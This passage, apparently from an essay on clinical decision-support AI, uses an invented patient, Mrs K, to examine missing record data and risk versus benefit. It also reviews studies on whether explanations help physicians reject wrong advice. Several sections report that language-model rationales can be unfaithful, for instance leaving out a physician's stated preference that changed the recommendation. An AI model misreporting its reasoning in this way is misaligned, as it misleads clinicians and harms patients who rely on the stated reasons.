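Changes in disease rates over time can also make predictions misleading. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* examined predictions of cardiovascular disease in English primary care, where the rate of the disease had changed over the years. Models that accounted for this change gave many people quite different risks from models that did not. Extrapolating to all of England, the paper estimated that the choice of model could wrongly put 3.8 million people in the group that needs statins. The usual performance measures did not detect the problem.

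### Wrong and missing inputs

Even a tool that suits patients like Mrs K may have the wrong facts about her. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* lists recalls of software that could bring up another patient's images when comparing scans and of software that could flip an image. A physician can guard against crude errors like these by checking the name, date and side of the body before considering the recommendation.

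Missing facts are harder to notice because software often has to fill them in with a default value. When the record did not mention oxygen treatment, the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham treated the patient as breathing ordinary air. This is usually right, since staff have little reason to record that a patient is not receiving oxygen. But if a nurse has fitted an oxygen mask and not yet recorded it, the model will not account for the patient's need for help with breathing.

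Mrs K's bleed is missing from her record in the same way. The FDA recommends that a tool warn the physician about missing inputs, which works when the tool expects a value and finds a blank, such as the result of a kidney test that nobody ordered. But her list of past illnesses looks complete without the bleed, so the tool has no blank to detect.

A useful screen would show where each fact came from and how old it is. "No bleeding recorded; last hospital letter received 14 months ago" would give the physician a better reason to ask about bleeding than "previous bleeding: none". The physician should also check facts that change quickly, such as weight, kidney function and current medicines. If correcting one of them does not change the recommendation, the error did not affect this decision, though it may affect the next one.

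### A prediction of risk is not a prediction of benefit

A physician can draw the wrong conclusion from a tool that has the right facts about a patient and estimates her risk correctly. For example, one pneumonia model rated asthma as protective because hospitals already gave patients with asthma intensive care.

The following invented figures show why its predictions could not tell a hospital whom to treat intensively.

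| | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths with intensive care | Care they usually received | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 20% | 5% | Intensive | 5% |
| Patients without asthma | 10% | 8% | Ordinary | 10% |

The model correctly predicts that patients with asthma are less likely to die. But intensive care lowers their risk of death by 15 percentage points and other patients' risk by only two. A hospital that reserved its intensive-care beds for the patients with the highest predicted risk would give them to the people who benefit least.

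More data of the same kind would not solve this, because each patient received only one kind of care and nobody could observe what would have happened with the other. Randomised trials help because chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups are otherwise similar.

Mrs K's physician has to watch for the same mistake. Suppose that 70% of the people with atrial fibrillation in the tool's training data took an anticoagulant, and that 2% of those who took it had a stroke each year, compared with 6% of those who didn't. The overall rate would be 3.2% a year. If the tool's developers ignored treatment, it might predict a yearly stroke risk of 3.2% for her. Her physician could mistake this for her risk without the drug and wrongly conclude that she has little need for it.

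Comparing the 2% with the 6% would not reliably show the drug's benefit either, because physicians often avoid giving anticoagulants to very frail patients, who may have more strokes for other reasons. Physicians can better estimate the benefit by estimating her risk without treatment and then applying the reduction found in trials. If her risk is 6% a year and the trials found a two-thirds reduction, the drug would prevent about four strokes a year among 100 people like her.

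The physician would then have to weigh this against the additional bleeding, which is harder. If the trials left out people who had bled recently, their bleeding figures are probably too low for Mrs K. The physician should also ask whether each risk on the screen is the risk with treatment, without treatment, or under whatever care past patients received.

### Warnings about the individual case

Some tools can show a physician that a particular prediction is unreliable. The simplest indicator is an uncertainty interval, like the one CRASH gives for head injuries. Riley and colleagues explain that it shows how much the estimate might have varied if the developers had studied a different sample of patients from the same population. The interval tends to be wider for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, because the developers had data on fewer such people.

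An interval is most useful near a decision threshold. Riley and colleagues suggest that if 60% of the plausible values are below the threshold and 40% are above it, the physician might look for more information before deciding. Taking uncertainty into account can also reverse the advice. They describe a man who wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The standard calculation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average over all the plausible values is 4.7%, so the advice would be against a biopsy.

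Such an interval covers only one source of error. It does not widen when a letter is missing or when the hospital's patients differ from those the developers studied, so it can be narrow even if the figure does not apply to this patient.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) proposes running a second algorithm alongside the main one to flag patients unlike those in the training data, by looking for unusual presentations, demographics or combinations of characteristics. If a patient is 81, for example, it could warn the physician that the tool was trained mostly on people in their fifties and sixties.

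An unusual patient isn't always difficult for the tool to assess, though, and physicians would learn to ignore flags if there were too many. Some failures also affect patients who are not rare. Toma and Yusupov mention image classifiers that were trained on people of all ages but failed on X-rays of children's wrists, where the growth plates make the bones look different from an adult's. A check for unfamiliar ages might have missed this because the training data included children.

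A third method, conformal prediction, gives the physician a list of possible answers that is longer for harder cases. Developers choose how often the list should contain the correct answer, say 90% of the time. They take cases with known diagnoses that they did not use for training, and look up the probability the tool gave to the correct diagnosis in each. They then find the cut-off that the correct diagnosis reached in 90% of these cases, with a small correction for the number of cases.

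Suppose the cut-off is 15%. For a breathless patient, the tool estimates a 55% probability of heart failure, 25% of pneumonia and 12% of pulmonary embolism, so it lists only heart failure and pneumonia. The method works with any model, however opaque, even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. As long as new patients come from the same population as the test cases, the list will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average.

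That guarantee does not apply to each patient or each kind of patient. Suppose the list is right for 900 of 1,000 patients overall, exactly as guaranteed. It could be right for 846 of the 900 patients with typical symptoms (94%) but only 54 of the 100 with unusual symptoms (54%).

Developers can reduce this problem by setting a separate cut-off for each group, such as people over 80, if they have enough cases. The guarantee then holds on average within each group, but developers cannot extend it to every individual without further assumptions or lists too long to be useful. The guarantee also counts leaving out a pulmonary embolism the same as leaving out a mild chest infection, so a physician still has to ask what would be most dangerous to miss.

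These warnings would probably not help Mrs K. They are all based on her record, which makes her look like many other patients, so the tool could give her a narrow interval and no flag.

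## Whether explanations help physicians catch wrong recommendations

An uncertainty interval wouldn't reveal that Mrs K's bleed was missing, but an explanation that mentioned "no recent bleeding" might. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help physicians notice such mistakes.

An explanation helps with a case check if physicians who see it accept more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones. The total number of good decisions can be misleading on its own. If a tool makes 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, a physician who accepts all 100 makes 80 good decisions without catching any of the wrong recommendations.

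| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

The explanations lead to ten more good decisions, but physicians follow 16 wrong recommendations instead of 10. Patients could be worse off if following wrong advice causes major bleeds and rejecting correct advice causes only short delays.

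Physicians can like an explanation, or feel more confident after reading it, without getting better at catching wrong recommendations. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian clinicians to rate three kinds of explanation for predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. The clinicians liked SHAP, which gives each factor a number, best. Half of the predictions were wrong, judged by what the hospital had actually done, and the clinicians knew that some were wrong. They still accepted 86% of them. Each clinician saw ten cases, so even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted about 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Nobody saw the predictions without explanations, so the explanations may not be the cause, but the clinicians' good opinion of them clearly didn't lead to careful checking.

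### A divided record

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed studies that each included at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline.

This count is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because it gives a small study the same weight as a large one. It also combines very different things, because the review included anything that researchers intended as a way to explain, support or clarify the AI's advice.

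In three studies, explanations tended to make clinicians perform worse when the AI was wrong. Two of those three are among the five that found an overall improvement, so the pattern in the invented table above does occur in practice. In two other studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as they should. Fewer than a third of the 45 studies in the review analysed right and wrong advice separately.

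### Heat maps that showed the fault

The best-known trial of explanations for wrong AI advice predates physicians' common use of language models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

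The participants first diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six patients with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to see image-based explanations as well.

| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
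| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations offset 2.3 points of the loss that the biased model caused (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect. Even at the top of that interval, more than a third of the loss would remain.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did show that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees a coloured patch on one elderly patient's X-ray may not realise that the model is responding to the bones, and may assume that it has detected something in the lungs that she missed.

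Heat maps may not add much to good advice either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

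### Written reasons for radiologists

Language models can produce written explanations, which should be easier to judge than a coloured patch. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

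The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice that GPT-4 had written in one of three formats:

- **Short answer:** a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- **List:** the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a brief justification.
- **Step-by-step reasons:** a chain of reasoning that leads to one diagnosis.

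Spitzer and colleagues left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice they showed radiologists. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) more often than those who received short answers. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians notice and correct the model's errors.

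Their figures for wrong advice do not fully support this conclusion. The ranges in the table cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed it when it was right | Radiologists followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

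Radiologists given step-by-step reasons followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as those given short answers. They followed its right diagnoses more often, and they also had one more right diagnosis to follow (16 of 20 instead of 15). Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but the advantage was no longer significant when they compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the cases where the format most affected GPT-4's answer.

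The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step reasons contained errors (94%) as when the reasons were correct (91%). If they had been relying on the reasons to judge the diagnosis, the errors should have led some of them to reject it. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text.

The list did worst, although it looks most like the way physicians reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities can seem complete, so the physician stops looking for a sixth. Few cases had wrong recommendations, and those cases differed between formats, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the result is another reason for a physician to write down her own diagnosis first.

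### False reasons for the usual dose

Another way to test whether physicians examine an explanation is to replace it with nonsense. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a tool that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients in Shanghai. Its explanations list the ten factors that mattered most, such as earlier doses and blood glucose readings, and how each affected the dose.

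Eight clinicians first chose doses for 40 cases without AI, then with the tool's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of three specialists.

| | Average difference from the specialists' dose | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
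| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

With the explanation, clinicians chose doses significantly closer to the specialists' than they did without AI. But the improvement from adding an explanation to the recommended dose was small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians were also seeing the same cases for the third time, which may have helped them. Their confidence rose at every step, so it would be a poor guide to how much the explanation improved their decisions.

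For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the factors and their effects to produce false explanations. Specialists checked that none of these described a plausible but rare situation. The clinicians still saw the tool's actual dose, and nobody told them the explanation was false. The AI's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

This shows that the clinicians paid some attention to the explanations. But He and colleagues measured the benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so it is unclear how much worse the doses became. Becoming less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation is sensible. The experiment also paired the tool's usual doses with false explanations, whereas Mrs K's physician needs to notice wrong advice that may come with a plausible explanation.

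### Noticing a dangerous dose

Physicians in intensive care treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, but experts often disagree about the right dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to use a computer to prescribe both for a series of patients. Some of the AI's recommendations came with a ranking of the factors behind them.

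Seeing the AI's recommendation alone changed the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour, compared with 85 ml an hour when doctors also saw the ranking that explained it. The explanation therefore didn't make the advice more influential. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were also unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. Because there was no agreed correct dose, the experiment couldn't show whether the doctors' decisions improved.

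*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which some of the advice was clearly dangerous. It put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients, choosing doses before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe. One called for a sharp increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

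The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from going ahead automatically, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. These results are encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme, and a moderately wrong dose would be harder to notice.

This result can't be attributed to the explanations, because every physician saw them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the physicians looked, as recorded by eye-tracking glasses. These physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. They fixated on each type of explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. That difference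 was not significant, but 19 physicians were too few to rule out a real one.

Festor and colleagues also report that physicians didn't look at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice, as they might have if they were trying to work out what had gone wrong. The physicians had already chosen a dose, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own. If they did this, the safeguard was their independent judgement, which could be weakened by seeing an explanation before choosing a dose.

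Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, also found that physicians can improve on poor advice. They gave 228 US critical-care physicians one of three types of AI advice on six difficult decisions. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose it 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think the simple recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. So physicians don't always need more information from the AI to think critically about its advice.

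### Why convincing reasons can mislead

These results are easier to understand if we treat an explanation as evidence that the advice is right. An explanation can help a physician tell right advice from wrong only if right advice tends to come with different explanations than wrong advice does.

Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and gives convincing reasons for 90% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a convincing explanation is then 90 divided by 80, or 1.125, so the explanation should raise the physician's confidence in the recommendation from 80% to only about 82%. If the explanation makes her feel almost certain, she would have been better off without it. If the tool gave convincing reasons for only 20% of its wrong recommendations, the same explanation would justify about 95% confidence.

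Mrs K's age and atrial fibrillation would be equally convincing reasons whether or not she had bled, so they can't help her physician find the mistake.

Language models are especially likely to cause this problem because they can produce a fluent argument for almost any diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a considerable number of errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found in two comparisons that written explanations of AI advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But the explanations did not help participants recognise wrong advice, which they overrode in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

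Clinicians may accept advice even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The researchers suggest that clinicians may accept a recommendation they doubt because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify.

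### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the system to its output, even if that reason is medically wrong. An unfaithful explanation can give a sensible reason that the system never used.

Researchers sometimes check only whether the explanation method reaches the same prediction as the model. Bergomi and colleagues found that SHAP did so in all 50 cases and a method based on decision trees did so in 48. But a model and its explanation can agree for different reasons, just as two physicians can agree on a diagnosis for different reasons.

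The insulin study shows how efforts to improve an explanation can make it less faithful to the model. He and colleagues built rules based on medical knowledge into their explanation method so that its output would match what specialists expect. For one patient, according to the original explanation, a smaller insulin dose followed by higher blood glucose had lowered the next recommended dose. This made no medical sense, and under the new rules the explanation became that the same combination had raised it. But the rules applied to the explanation, not to the model that calculated the dose. If the model had responded wrongly to the blood glucose, the original explanation would have been a useful warning, and the correction would have hidden it.

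Researchers can test whether a language model's explanation is faithful by changing a detail in the question and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change too. Suppose a model recommends an anticoagulant for Mrs K only when the question mentions that her physician favours one. If the rationale discusses only her age and stroke risk, it omits the physician's preference, which changed the recommendation. This is a realistic risk, since Lopez and colleagues found that models borrowed from clinicians' notes even when told to analyse a case independently.

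Spitzer and colleagues cite research that found that language models' explanations don't faithfully reflect how the models reach their decisions, and so are little help in verifying the reasoning. In their own experiment, GPT-4 sometimes gave an incorrect explanation for a correct diagnosis, which shows that a physician shouldn't accept or reject a diagnosis based only on whether its explanation is correct. It doesn't prove that the explanation was unfaithful, because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a recent review, warns that most explanation methods make a system look more interpretable than it is.

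### When checking is easier than trusting

An explanation can contain claims worth checking even if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its recommendation, but whether a physician checks them depends partly on how much work it takes. A physician who receives 20 recommendations a day would need more than three hours to check them at ten minutes each, and would probably end up trusting most of them or ignoring the tool. If the screen showed her exactly what to check and each check took 30 seconds, she would need only ten minutes.

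This helps explain why some explanations help physicians catch wrong recommendations and others don't. A heat map may help a radiologist find a lump faster, but she still has the difficult part, deciding whether it is cancer. A ranking of 20 factors in a sepsis recommendation is no easier to judge than the recommended dose. By contrast, a physician can check "no bleeding in the past year" with Mrs K in a few seconds, and her answer doesn't depend on the tool.

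| What the physician sees | How she can check it | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A heat map | Look at the highlighted area herself | What the model made of that area |
| A ranking of factors | Compare it with medical knowledge | Facts the tool never had |
| A fact about the patient | Ask her, examine her or look at the original result | Other facts that are wrong or missing |
| A cited guideline or trial | Open it and read the relevant passage | Whether better evidence points the other way |

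There is some evidence that people value material they can check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 members of the public to decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about factual claims. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. They overwhelmingly named these documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to them if the explanation seemed flawed. An explanation that seems sound may therefore discourage people from checking. Physicians might behave differently, because they know much more about their subject but have less time.

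Citations help only if people read them, and Warren and colleagues mention earlier research in which people opened at least one source behind a language model's answer only 22–28% of the time. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows how serious this could be in medicine. The 46 physicians in the study answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. The researchers also examined how physicians responded when the model disagreed with them.

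| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and switched to the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and switched to the model's wrong answer | 8% | 65% |

When the model's answer had no supporting citation, physicians were about four times as likely to switch to it if it was right as if it was wrong. When it had one, they were only about 1.2 times as likely. Physicians were more willing to follow answers with citations, but much worse at telling the good ones from the bad. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they had a supporting citation, so other differences between the answers may explain part of this.

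A real citation can also support a wrong recommendation. A guideline may correctly state that people with atrial fibrillation benefit from anticoagulants, while a separate section advises delaying them after a bleed. A tool that cites the guideline should show the passage it used and which patients that passage covers. Mrs K's physician could then quickly see whether the passage applies to someone who bled six weeks ago.

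### What defenders of explanations can reply

Supporters of explanations can fairly say that many of these experiments tested poor ones. Nagendran and colleagues admit that their 2023 study used a very basic kind of explanation, a ranking of factors, and some doctors in the study thought the factors made no physiological sense. Jackson and colleagues found some evidence that explanations of individual recommendations work better than general information about the model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study that deliberately mixed right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians who were given explanations did better overall at agreeing with the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones.

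So explanations may sometimes help, but a better explanation might also be more persuasive when the advice is wrong. Developers who claim that their explanations protect patients should test them with wrong recommendations that look plausible, and report how often physicians reject those recommendations with and without the explanations.

Explanations also help people other than the treating physician. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong sign that a patient would soon die. The prediction may have been accurate at that hospital, but it could become wrong if priests began visiting more patients. An auditor who examines the model can see this problem before anyone uses it.

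Auditors have an advantage over a physician because they can compare many cases. One heat map that highlights an elderly patient's bones might look like an accident, but the same pattern in 50 of 100 elderly patients would be hard to miss. The explanations that failed to help clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues might have helped a hospital reject the biased model. But auditors need explanations that accurately reflect how the model works, including the parts that make no medical sense.

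The other reply is that explanations help physicians talk with patients, as Chan argues. None of the experiments described here measured whether patients understood more or made better choices. An explanation could still give Mrs K's physician something useful to discuss, as long as she doesn't present a language model's rationale as the real cause of its recommendation. If the tool lists the facts it used, she can tell Mrs K that the list includes her age and heart rhythm but not her bleed. Mrs K could then point out anything else that is missing or wrong.

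## Whether the recommendation serves the patient's own aims

Suppose Mrs K's physician adds the missing bleed to the record, so that the tool has every relevant medical fact. Its recommendation could still be wrong for her, because medical facts don't determine how bad a stroke would be for her compared with a bleed. A recommendation to treat combines a prediction of the likely outcomes with a choice about which of them matter most.

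### The goal inside a recommendation

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains that decision analysis separates probabilities, which measure how likely each outcome is, from utilities, which measure how good or bad it would be for someone. In one example, a 14-year-old boy is short for his age but has no known medical reason for it. He, his physician and the insurer could all accept the same prediction and still disagree about whether to treat him. The physician may think a small gain in height isn't worth two years of daily growth hormone injections, while the boy thinks even two centimetres would be. The insurer may disagree with both.

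Developers choose a goal when they decide what a system should predict. Tan and colleagues describe an algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care. Its developers trained it to predict healthcare costs, as if people who needed more care always cost more. But some patients cost little because they have trouble getting care, and the algorithm was more likely to select white patients than Black patients. It did what its developers designed it to do, so testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

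### A ranking by survival

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, applies this concern to IBM's Watson for Oncology. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system, which also searched the published literature. It sorted cancer treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer returning.

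McDougall objects that the ranking put survival first for every patient without making this choice explicit. One person with terminal cancer may want more chemotherapy, while another may prefer palliative care, which aims at comfort. The physician and patient might also mistake the ranking for a purely medical finding and never discuss what the patient wants. McDougall warns that medicine, which has moved away from letting doctors decide what is best for patients, could end up letting computers decide instead.

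McDougall wants "value-flexible" AI, which would take the patient's goals into account when ranking treatments. A patient who cared most about staying independent would then see a different ranking from one who wanted to live as long as possible. She thinks such a system could improve on current practice, because many physicians don't involve patients much in decisions and the software could prompt them to ask about goals.

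But an AI's values can also be adjusted to serve other people's goals. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of the 14-year-old boy and told it to take the perspective of his physician, then an insurance company, then his parents. A physician who uses an adjustable system therefore needs to know whether her hospital or an insurer has already given it such instructions.

### Adding the patient's values afterwards

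Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that McDougall fails to distinguish giving evidence-based advice from making the decision. If the system only advises, the physician and patient can consider the patient's values afterwards, even if nobody knows how the system made its predictions. McDougall anticipates this reply, arguing that the patient's values should determine the ranking from the start, and that discussing them only once the list is finished gives the patient a smaller role.

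Whether it is too late by then depends on what the system shows. Suppose it gives separate estimates for two cancer treatments:

| | Alive after five years | Lasting nerve damage in the hands |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 80% | 40% |
| Treatment B | 77% | 5% |

A professional violinist might well choose B. If the four figures are accurate for patients like her, her physician can help her choose without knowing how the system calculated them. Considering her values after the system has produced the figures works well in this case.

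If the screen shows only that A ranks first and B second, the physician can reject the ranking but can't adjust it to suit the violinist. She doesn't know whether the difference in survival is three points or 30, or whether nerve damage affected the ranking at all. She learns even less from a single recommendation with no alternatives.

Separate estimates also have to cover the outcomes the patient cares about. She can't tell from figures for survival and nerve damage whether she will be able to live alone. If a tool combines strokes and major bleeds into one prediction of "serious events", it treats them as equally bad, even if the patient considers one worse.

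### When nobody can say why a treatment ranks low

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch accept that a physician and patient can discuss values after seeing an opaque system's advice, and can look for another treatment if the advice conflicts with those values. They are more concerned about whether the patient can understand her options. They imagine Mary, who has a poorly understood type of breast cancer. A system more accurate than any physician ranks removing both breasts as the treatment most likely to succeed, and gives hormone treatment, which Mary would much prefer, a low probability of success. Her physician can explain the side effects of each treatment, but not why hormone treatment would be so much less likely to work. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary can't make a properly informed decision.

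Mary can still make a reasonable decision without knowing why the treatments' success rates differ. Suppose surgery has a 90% chance of success and hormone treatment 60%. She can decide whether avoiding the operation is worth lowering her chance of success by 30 percentage points, much as patients make decisions based on trial results. Knowing the reason for the difference would help her most if it showed that the 60% didn't apply to her. For example, the figure might be low because many earlier patients stopped taking their tablets, while Mary is confident that she would continue.

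Like Chan, Bjerring and Busch reject the comparison with drugs that work in unknown ways, because physicians can at least describe the trials that tested a drug. A neural network might base its prediction on a mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that makes no sense to anyone. This is a real difference, but Gerdes argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can provide much of the explainability that patients and physicians need to make their own decisions. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that their examples are extreme and that many medical AI systems will be less opaque.

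A physician who expects her patient to distrust an unexplained recommendation may be tempted to suggest a less effective treatment that she can explain. She would do better to tell the patient about both treatments and admit what she can't explain, since the patient may care more about the success rate than about the reasons for it.

### Mrs K's risks of stroke and bleeding

The following figures for Mrs K are invented. Without treatment, her risk of a stroke is 5% a year. An anticoagulant cuts that risk by 65%, or 3.25 percentage points. For an average patient of her age, it also adds 1.5 points a year to the risk of a major bleed. If a stroke and a major bleed are equally bad, the benefit is larger than the harm. A tool with no record of her recent bleed would therefore recommend treatment.

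Once the physician has added the bleed to the record, the estimated extra risk of major bleeding from the drug rises to 4 percentage points. If 1,000 people like Mrs K took the drug for a year, it would prevent about 33 strokes and cause 40 major bleeds. If a stroke and a major bleed are counted as equally bad, the drug would now do more harm than good.

But Mrs K has said she fears a disabling stroke more than another bleed. Suppose she considers a stroke three times as bad. The gain of 3.25 points then counts as 9.75, compared with 4 for the extra bleeding, so treatment is again the better option.

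| | Weighted gain from fewer strokes | Harm from extra bleeding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed missing, equal weights | 3.25 | 1.5 | Treat |
| Bleed included, equal weights | 3.25 | 4 | Don't treat |
| Bleed included, stroke three times as bad | 9.75 | 4 | Treat |

The break-even weight is 4 divided by 3.25, or about 1.2. If Mrs K considers a stroke more than 1.2 times as bad as a major bleed, the sum favours treatment. Her physician therefore needs to establish only that the weight is clearly above 1.2, not that it is exactly three.

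She doesn't need a precise figure for the bleeding risk either, which helps because the true risk after a recent bleed is hard to know. With a weight of three, treatment remains the better choice until the extra risk reaches 9.75 points a year, more than twice the estimate.

The final sum supports the tool's original recommendation, but only because Mrs K dreads a stroke more than a second bleed. The tool would give the same advice to a woman with the same record and the same missing letter who dreaded both equally, and on these figures that advice would be wrong.

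### What the sum leaves out

The sum compares a year of treatment with a year without it, so it leaves out the option of starting later. Suppose half of the 4 extra points of bleeding risk fall in the next six weeks, while the source of the bleed is still healing. In those six weeks, the drug would lower her stroke risk by only about 0.4 points, or 1.1 after weighting, which is less than the 2 extra points of bleeding risk. Over the rest of the year, the weighted gain would be 8.6 points, compared with the other 2 points of bleeding risk.

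On these figures, the best plan is to wait six weeks and then start treatment. A tool that can only recommend treating or not treating would never suggest this plan, and neither would a physician who only compared the yearly benefit with the yearly harm.

The sum also treats all strokes as alike and all major bleeds as alike, although some are fatal and others leave no lasting damage. It ignores the inconvenience of treatment and anything that happens after the first year. These simplifications matter less when the difference between the two sides is large, as it is for Mrs K after the first six weeks.

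### How to find out what matters more to her

Mrs K's physician knows that she fears a stroke more than a major bleed, but not how much more. Yu and colleagues describe several ways to measure this. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in poor health for certain and a gamble that leads to either full health or death. The questioner varies the odds until the person has no preference. If Mrs K had no preference between life after a stroke and a gamble with a 70% chance of full health, or between life after a major bleed and a gamble with a 90% chance, the losses would be 0.3 and 0.1, making a stroke three times as bad.

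Few people find such questions easy, and Yu and colleagues warn that the answers can depend on how the questioner frames the choice. Researchers often use average weights from surveys instead, but these may not match the patient's own.

Mrs K's physician can ask a simpler question, such as whether she would accept a treatment that caused two major bleeds for every stroke it prevented. If she would, she considers a stroke at least twice as bad as a major bleed, which is well above the threshold of 1.2. If she hesitates, the decision is close and deserves a longer conversation.

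### Whether language models respond to patients' wishes

A physician could instead tell a language model what the patient wants and ask for a recommendation. Recent studies give some reasons for caution.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and 25 physicians on 50 dilemmas, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options that favoured different values. In 24 of them, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. The models' answers didn't vary more on the cases that divided the physicians.

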